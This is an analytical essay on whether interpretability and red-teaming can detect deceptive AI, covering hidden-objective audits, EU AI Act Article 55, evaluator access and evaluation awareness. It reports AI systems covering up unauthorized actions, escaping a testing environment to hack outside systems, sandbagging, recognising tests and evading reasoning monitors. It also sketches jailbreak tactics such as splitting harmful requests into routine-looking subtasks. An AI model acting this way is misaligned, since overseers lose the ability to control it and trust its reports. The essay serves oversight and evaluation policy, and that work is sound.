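Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that finding a circuit for deception is evidence of deception, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because researchers may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough to rule it out. In a model with 500 billion parameters, the last 0.01 per cent is 50 million parameters, about two-fifths as many as in GPT-2 small.

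A commenter under Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get round this by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that the best existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they covered. The suggestion is sound in principle but far from practical use.

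### What planted flaws reveal about error rates

Researchers need cases where they already know the answer to measure how often a method is wrong. They can make thousands of these cases for probes. But even a probe with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers. If a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are lies, the probe will flag 95 lies and about 10,000 honest answers. That many false alarms may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to read, but not for deciding whether to fine a company.

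Researchers have no set of frontier models known to be deceptive, so they plant flaws in models deliberately. The best-known example is the exercise Amodei described, in which teams at Anthropic searched a model for a planted flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model picked up the general aim and began to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for.

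Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, trick prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and someone might be able to find the flaw from the training data without examining the model's activations. The sample is also too small to establish an error rate. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent. And since every team had a flawed model, the exercise did not measure how often auditors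 would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

Later work covers a wider range of flaws. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals. The alterations included backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, and the comparison helped an auditor find the planted behavior. To make the same comparison, an inspector would need a right of access to the earlier version of the model as well as the finished one.

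Developers now use these methods on models they sell. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic examined the model's activations as part of a safety audit. Researchers suppressed the activations that indicated the model had recognised a test, and in some tests it then behaved worse. An ordinary test could not have shown this, because its result would have included any effect of that recognition.

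Anthropic's interpretability team also helps investigate incidents. These have included cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Investigators want to know what led the model to act as it did, and its own account may be unreliable.

Lindsey also gives a reason to expect more demand for such work. Many safety checks depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, inspectors will learn less from what models write and, whether or not the methods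 are ready, will need to examine activations more often.

### Could a developer game the inspection?

None of these audits faced a developer trying to defeat them, but a law would give developers a reason to try. If a certificate depended on a deception probe, a developer could train its model until the probe stopped reacting, and the model might learn either to be honest or just to represent lies differently. This could also happen by accident if the probe's outputs leaked into the training data. UK AISI's open questions include how lie detectors weaken under such training and whether detectors built on today's models will work on more capable ones.

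Scores for explanations can be gamed too. Mahale used four, and other researchers had already shown how to inflate two of them without changing the model's predictions or the explanation. A company with a required score to meet could improve its score without understanding its model any better.

Interpretability can also expose this kind of gaming. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and developers can cite a low score on a test of that knowledge as proof that they worked. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the models' neurons helped to show how. An inspector could use this evidence without understanding the whole model, because finding the knowledge anywhere in it disproves the claim that it was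 removed. For now, interpretability methods are much more useful for refuting safety claims than for establishing them.

### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

The outlook for understanding whole models may have improved in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. The most famous example of a neuron that seemed to mix unrelated things, in an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

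Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only 1.7 per cent of an earlier model's neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that begin to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

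Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the 90 per cent a rough indication. That figure depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as "one thing". Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), publishing with Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the Gospels, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

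*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, covers one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote short descriptions of its neurons, and a second model used those descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, because a description of a neuron for Colorado only has to distinguish Colorado from random text, not from Utah. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts of the model studied raised Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

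However, larger models take more work to inspect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An inspector might have a clear description of each of those neurons and still not know what they do together.

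Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also unimpressed, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a top model works, Newsroom America reported. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining how the model reaches an answer.

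If neurons turn out to be the right units, regulators could measure coverage, because anyone can count a model's neurons, whereas the number of features is unknown. A developer could report that it had tested descriptions for 96 per cent of the neurons and list the rest, and an inspector could check a random sample of 500. This measure would leave out the attention components, which move information between words, and combinations of neurons that are harmless separately but could be harmful together. Mahale's study did not test circuits built from neurons, which may prove more repeatable than the circuits it did test.

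### Should a law require it anyway?

In 2025, Amodei objected to a mandate on the grounds that nobody could say what a law should require companies to do, and his objection has held up well. The researchers best placed to write a standard have become less interested in the complete understanding that a strict standard would require. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic over the past year. A law that made release conditional on full understanding would push companies back towards a goal that two leading teams no longer prioritize.

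Amodei was not a neutral judge, since a mandate would have bound Anthropic. But it would have constrained competitors with smaller interpretability teams more, and he wrote in the same essay that Anthropic would try to turn its lead in the field into a commercial advantage. The objection applies to requiring a model to pass an interpretability test. A legislature could still adopt something like Mahale's rule, under which a company that relied on interpretability evidence would have to report how much the result changed with the settings. The regulator would not need to decide which settings were right, but it would need to check that the company had not left out settings that gave unfavorable results.

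Amodei presented interpretability as a way to catch deception that a model's answers would conceal. Nanda replied that Amodei was comparing the known faults of behavioral tests with an idealised version of interpretability, when real interpretability also has deep problems. Nanda thinks neither method is likely to achieve very high reliability against a system far more intelligent than people, roughly defining "very high" as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

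The case for using both behavioral tests and interpretability depends on how much their failures overlap. If there are 100 dangerously flawed models, behavioral tests might catch 80 and interpretability 50. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, interpretability will catch half of the 20 models the tests missed, and only 10 will go undetected. If it catches only models the tests already caught, 20 will go undetected and interpretability will have added nothing. Nanda expects the methods to be somewhat independent, which is plausible because a model that behaves well under observation may still have suspicious activations, but nobody has measured this on frontier models.

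A supporter of a mandate could fairly reply that the law often requires imperfect checks. Several bills require behavioral tests, which don't reach 99.9 per cent either. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's aims without interpretability. If so, waiting for the methods to mature means releasing models without an important check. Nanda's forecast might also prove wrong, as Nanda acknowledged, because it left out what large numbers of AI systems doing research could do. Agents already wrote the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's study.

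The other argument for a mandate is that it would force companies to invest in interpretability. Developers earn money by releasing more capable models, not by understanding existing ones, so they will spend less on understanding than the public would want. They would spend more if they could not sell a model without a certificate. Congress tried this approach with cars in 1970, ordering manufacturers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent before the technology was ready. The deadlines slipped, but manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars from 1975.

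Inspectors could measure the carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust with an instrument, so a manufacturer could meet the standard only by emitting less of it. No comparable instrument exists for interpretability. Companies would invest in whatever the certifying body accepted, which might be attractive circuit diagrams or a high score on a measure they had learned to inflate. They would also have a reason to keep using the approved method after researchers had found a better one. Forcing investment makes sense once there is a measure that improves only when understanding does, and the neuron work might eventually supply one.

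### Paying for research and opening up the models

A government can pay for interpretability research without setting a standard that every developer must meet. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends making this research a strategic priority in the US research plan and supporting it with grants, prizes and tax credits. It also proposes advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a specification. The memo's second recommendation is that federal agencies use red-teaming to find security weaknesses and have interpretability researchers work on fixing them. Its third is that agencies favor interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, by adding the risk of an opaque system to its price.

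The purchasing proposals have the same problem as a mandate. If an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million, somebody has to decide whether the added interpretability is worth the extra $1 million. The memo acknowledges that this requires ranking interpretability efforts and that standard metrics may be premature. Grants don't require such a ranking. A funder could pay three groups to repeat Mahale's study on larger models, or to run the hidden-objectives audit with 40 teams and some unflawed models, and the results would be useful whatever they were.

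Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, while the frontier models that motivate the research are often proprietary. Researchers therefore work on small or open models and hope that the findings carry over. Developers can refuse access however large the grant, so a law could do more than funding to open frontier models to outside researchers.

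Such a law could require the largest developers to let approved researchers run experiments on current models, on the developer's own servers if necessary to keep the weights from being copied elsewhere. The hidden-objectives audit suggests that access should include the training data, and Shone and Dunlap's comparisons suggest that it should include earlier versions of the models. Researchers would have to be free to publish failures, with a delay or redactions where a result would help someone remove a model's safeguards. Developers would bear some security risk and would need staff to support the researchers. Access would also have to come with funding, because few universities could afford to run the thousands of experiments on a frontier model that a study like Mahale's requires.

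## What would a legal duty to red-team a model involve?

European law already requires developers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests on them and document the results. The law states this duty in part of one sentence, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default are those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes specifically from these models' advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect across the EU, such as harm to public health, security or fundamental rights.

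Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against cyberattacks. Red-teaming is part of evaluation, which must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

The article does not specify who the attackers should be, how long they should have, or what result would make a model unfit for release. Recital 114, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market. It allows either internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". Based on these two texts alone, a developer could argue that a week of testing by its own staff was enough.

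### What the Code of Practice adds

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes that argument much harder to defend. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission accepts following it as a way to show compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that it complies in another way.

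The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Signatories to the Code must carry out "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. They can combine methods such as exams, red-teaming and uplift studies, but the work must be rigorous. The Code's criteria for rigor resemble those Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed for European evaluations, which include internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A hacking test lacks internal validity if a bug lets the model read the answer from a file, and external validity if the practice network has none of a real network's defenses. It is not reproducible if a second team following the same instructions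 gets a very different score.

Testers also need enough people, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Responsibility must rest with identifiable people inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides it into four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. People in these roles must get the staff, money, information and computing power they need.

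The biggest addition is that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, in addition to their own assessments. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, describes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could become important, and a developer that starts looking late will find that exception easier to use.

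The AI Office has therefore begun to define who is suitable as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to evaluation experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject and the testing methods, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

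### A required test from start to finish

Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: cyber offence, such as a model helping a criminal shut down a hospital's computers; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

"Cyber offence" is too vague to test, so the team first describes an attacker. This might be one person who can run existing hacking tools but not write new ones, and who has two weeks and €5,000 to spend on the model. The team then builds 40 practice networks modelled on hospital networks. The model succeeds on a network if it encrypts a marked file on the server that holds patient records.

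Next, before seeing any results, the team should decide what will count as failure. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the limit just above the model's score. Here it sets two limits. If the model can break into 10 or more of the 40 networks without its safeguards, it will need strong safeguards before release. Those safeguards will fail the test if any method of bypassing them works on more than 5 per cent of harmful requests. The Code makes signatories define and justify such limits but does not supply the numbers, so a less cautious company could propose 30 networks instead of 10.

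The team then tries to draw out the model's full ability. It uses a version without refusal training, gives it hacking tools and software that lets it work through long tasks, and allows it many attempts. The Code requires developers to match the effort that a realistic attacker would make, and to guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. Repeated attempts make a large difference. If the model breaks into a particular network on 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

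1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A team that allowed only one attempt would probably record that network as secure, even though a patient criminal would probably get in. With 20 attempts at each network, the model breaks into 14 of the 40, which is over the first limit.

The red-teamers then attack the safeguards by trying to get the same help from the version the company plans to sell, which has refusal training and filters. One of them splits each harmful request into small tasks that look like routine maintenance. She tries this with 200 requests, and the model complies with 60.

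Scoring the practice networks is easy, since the marked file is either encrypted or not. The 60 answers need expert judgment, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give bad advice. Specialists check the answers against a marking guide and find that 12 would not have worked, so the method succeeded on 48 of 200 requests, or 24 per cent, well over the second limit.

The developer has to report these findings to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists external evaluations and mitigation efforts among the report's contents. In this case, a useful report would include the 14 networks, the 24 per cent, the number of attempts and the exact model version. Reporting continues after release. For example, the developer would have two days to report an incident that affected critical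 infrastructure.

Finally, to fix the fault, the developer adds a filter that reads the whole conversation instead of one request at a time, then tests again. The maintenance trick now works on only 2 requests out of 200. But new red-teamers pose as the hospital's own security staff and get useful help with 24 out of 200, or 12 per cent, so the model still fails. It would have passed if the developer had repeated only the attack it already knew about. The team should also check how often the new filter refuses real security staff, since they need much of the same information as criminals.

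Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The company makes this judgment itself, although the AI Office can question it. Even a pass would show only that these attackers did not get past the model's safeguards in the time they had.

### How much outside testers can see

The Code entitles outside evaluators to "appropriate" access but does not list what that includes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels, each matched to one of the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate". Each level includes everything in the one before it.

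| Access level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Read its answers and written reasoning; use a version without refusal training; switch filters off | Sensitive topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it; see the probability of each word; see how the filters respond | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
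| AL3 (white-box) | View and change its activations; fine-tune it towards any goal they define; test the filters separately | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" methods |

AL1 gives testers much more than an ordinary customer gets, and would be enough for most of the exercise in the hospital example. But testers who can only read answers may miss rare ones. If a model gives a particular dangerous instruction in one answer out of 1,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that it won't appear in 500 answers. A tester with AL2 access can supply the wording of the instruction and use the word probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to produce it.

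With AL3 access, an outside evaluator could use a probe to look for signs that the model was holding back. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying full white-box access on a closed commercial model. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results.

The researchers matched these levels to the Code based on their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may disagree. They treat AL1 as the minimum for signatories, but that may be too low for a new flagship model. The Code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, and an evaluator can hardly meet that standard without state-of-the-art access. The AI Office could therefore reasonably demand AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

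Giving testers more access creates security risks. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design, and a leaked list of successful attacks would be useful to criminals. Developers can limit these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving testers accounts that expire. Longer access also takes up employees' time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much during the four weeks that the testers assess something different from the product.

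Outside evaluators have been as short of time as of access. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, when the Act's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. A week is enough to try known attacks, but seldom enough to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. Deeper access would not fully make up for this, since testers need time to use it.

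The European Commission can demand more access for its own evaluations than the Code gives outside testers. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to request a model's source code and weights, and to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare its model for the questions. In April, the Future of Life Institute urged the Commission to name the types of access in the regulation, and the final text does so.

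### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people at the start (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended a safety unit of 100.

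On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators. It also asked what they did with outside safety recommendations.

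Two incidents from the summer then became the first test of the Act's reach. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In October Virkkunen urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Article 55 requires the tests but does not expressly make release depend on passing them.

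Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models even if their developers never release them. If the exemption does apply, the EU can require developers to red-team their models but has little control over how safely they do it, which would be a serious gap. Realistic hacking tests require a capable agent with working tools, so a duty to run them should come with a duty to contain the agent.

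Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. In an open letter, three civil society groups and several researchers called for these requests to be followed by model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In the hospital example, the AI Office would learn about the 14 networks from the developer and would have to repeat part of the test to check the figure.

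### The American duty to share results

The United States had a narrower duty for less than 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and their red-team results. The order did not itself set a minimum amount of testing, so a company that did little testing would have had few results to report.

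In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used these powers to obtain safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Article 55 is more durable because repealing it would require new EU legislation. But legislation can also change quickly under pressure, as it did in 2026 when the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

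### Should the law name a method or an outcome?

A legislature could write the hospital test into law, specifying the 40 networks, the software that runs the agent and the 20 attempts. Or it could require that no model enable a person of modest skill to shut down a hospital, and leave the developer to show that its model complies.

The rule about methods is easier to follow and to check, since an official only has to confirm that the developer ran the test correctly. But the test will become outdated as agent software and models improve. Suppose a model breaks into 8 of the 40 networks, two below the limit, and a year later somebody writes better agent software that lets the same model break into 15. The developer can keep using the old software and still comply with the law. It also has a reason not to try the new software, because the result could only cause it trouble. And once every new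 model can break into all 40 networks, the score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

Under the rule about outcomes, tests with the better software would show that the model had been over the limit all along. The developer would have to add safeguards or withdraw a product that it had sold in good faith. This rule is better for hospitals but makes the law less predictable for companies. It works only if somebody keeps testing the model and the available methods can measure the outcome. Otherwise, a developer could present a weak test as proof, and the regulator could not point to a specific requirement that the developer had broken.

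Article 55 takes a middle course by requiring methods that reflect the state of the art. The duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without legislators having to amend the law. However, someone has to decide what counts as the state of the art, and much of the expertise is in the companies the rule is supposed to constrain.

European technical standards could bring back the problem of ageing methods. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code gives no such presumption. If a standard from 2028 prescribed the old agent software, a developer could still rely on that standard in 2030, after every serious tester had stopped using the software. To keep standards current, Paskov and colleagues proposed a dedicated EU task force on evaluations.

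The parts of a test best suited to a statute are those that will stay useful as attack methods change. These include having the developer set the limit before seeing the results, give outsiders a version without safeguards, and retest with new attacks after a fix. The choice of practice networks and agent software belongs in guidance that a regulator can revise within months. The Code's testing period of 20 business days falls somewhere between the two. Four weeks is reasonable for a new flagship model, but a company that updates its model every month would be testing almost continuously unless most updates qualified for the exception for comparably safe models.

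## What can red-teaming show about a model, and what can it miss?

Red-teaming can prove that a model has a fault, but not that it has none. If a tester gets one set of working instructions for a nerve agent, the safeguards can fail, however many other requests the model refuses. If she tries 3,000 times and gets nothing, the model may be safe, or she may have stopped too early. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

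### How much does a clean result prove?

Let p be the share of requests on which the model fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By the usual convention, testers rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

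After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need three million trials without a failure. Software can run that many simple tests, but an expert who spends ten minutes on each trial would need 500 hours for 3,000 and about 250 years of full-time work for three million.

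A failure rate measured in red-teaming applies only to uses of the kind that the testers tried. If one use in 10,000 is a request for help with a weapon, a million uses contain 100 such requests, and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would probably produce no failures. A company that quotes a failure rate should therefore say whether it means failures per attack or per use.

The trials also have to be independent. A team might reach 3,000 trials by taking 30 dangerous requests and wording each in 100 ways. If the model treats all the wordings of a request alike, the team has in effect run only 30 trials, and the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

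Attackers cause a bigger problem, because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. There is a 74 per cent chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) that 3,000 random trials will not include one. An attacker who changes her approach after each refusal may find one in an afternoon. She and anyone she shares it with can then reuse it, and for them the safeguards will fail close to 100 per cent of the time.

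Good red-teamers adapt in the same way, which is why they find faults that an exam would miss. But it also means their attempts are not a random sample, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply. An expert's 3,000 failed attempts are better evidence of safety than 3,000 random ones, but nobody can say how much better.

A result may also no longer hold when the setting changes. Developers connect models to new tools, and customers give them instructions and files that no tester saw. The AI Security Institute found that even within hacking, a model's performance could vary greatly between kinds of task, so a low score on one kind was not enough to judge how much the model could help with the others. The institute also had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most that a determined attacker could get from a model.

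### Models that recognize a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would with a customer. This is doubtful because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or perform below its ability in a test of dangerous abilities.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting the samples in which it mentions that it may be in a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48 per cent of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in these tests than elsewhere. *‘I think you’re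 testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Anthropic's system card put the rate of such remarks at about 13 per cent in an automated audit.

The figures for OpenAI's 2026 models are higher. Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

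GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, treats this as bad news because, if models are getting better at recognizing tests, the same score is weaker evidence of good behavior than it was a year ago. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves any worse with customers.

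The models behind the 14 and 41.1 per cent figures faced different tests and settings, so we can't conclude that awareness has tripled. The rate also doesn't rise with every new model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulations of research work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no sabotage. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 remarked on being in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, although both models could tell tests from real use when asked.

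Counts of this kind miss any recognition that a model does not write down. OpenAI researchers study a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside its task. They warn that, as training continues, this reasoning may no longer be legible in what the model writes. A falling count could therefore mean that a model recognizes fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less.

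A correlation between a model recognizing a test and behaving better does not by itself show that recognition changes behavior. Apollo found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions, such as hiding what it had done, in samples where it mentioned an alignment test, but the pattern came from differences between test scenarios.

| | Obviously artificial scenario | Realistic scenario | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
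| Runs in which the model mentions a test | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Covert actions in those runs | 8 (2%) | 5 (10%) | 13 (2.9%) |
| Runs in which it does not | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |
| Covert actions in those runs | 12 (2%) | 95 (10%) | 107 (6.9%) |

Mentioning a test appears to cut covert actions by more than half in the combined figures, but it makes no difference within each scenario.

Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested gives better evidence, because researchers change one thing and see what follows. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved worse in some tests, which supports the worry that ordinary tests make models look better than they are. This evidence comes from one model, and researchers have to check that suppressing unrelated activations doesn't have the same effect.

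The damage depends on how often the model recognizes a test. If it recognizes 40 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 1,800 of 3,000 clean trials count, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 per cent, which is a small loss. If it recognizes 99 per cent, only 30 trials count and the limit is about 10 per cent. The problem is probably worse than these figures suggest, because the tests a model is most likely to recognize may be the ones about extreme situations, where good behavior matters most. Bad results are still informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it has recognized the test has a real fault.

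### Abilities that outgrow the tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

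The test tasks have to get longer at the same rate. To measure a model with a horizon of 27 hours, testers need some tasks that take people longer than that, and they need people to do them. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, the work takes 3,200 hours, and a few months later the testers need even longer tasks.

The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every way it tested of treating this uncertainty. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. METR's method is therefore better suited to showing how fast models improve than to deciding whether a model has passed a legal limit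 of, say, 40 hours.

Other abilities can't be scored against an answer key. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its staff then scored, and to judge the quality of philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), none of the designs was clearly useful, and the models judged arguments worse than people did. Training has improved models most where software can check the answer, so a high score in coding doesn't show that a model can choose a good research question. That ability would matter a great deal if AI began to run AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the open-ended tests but said much more work was needed.

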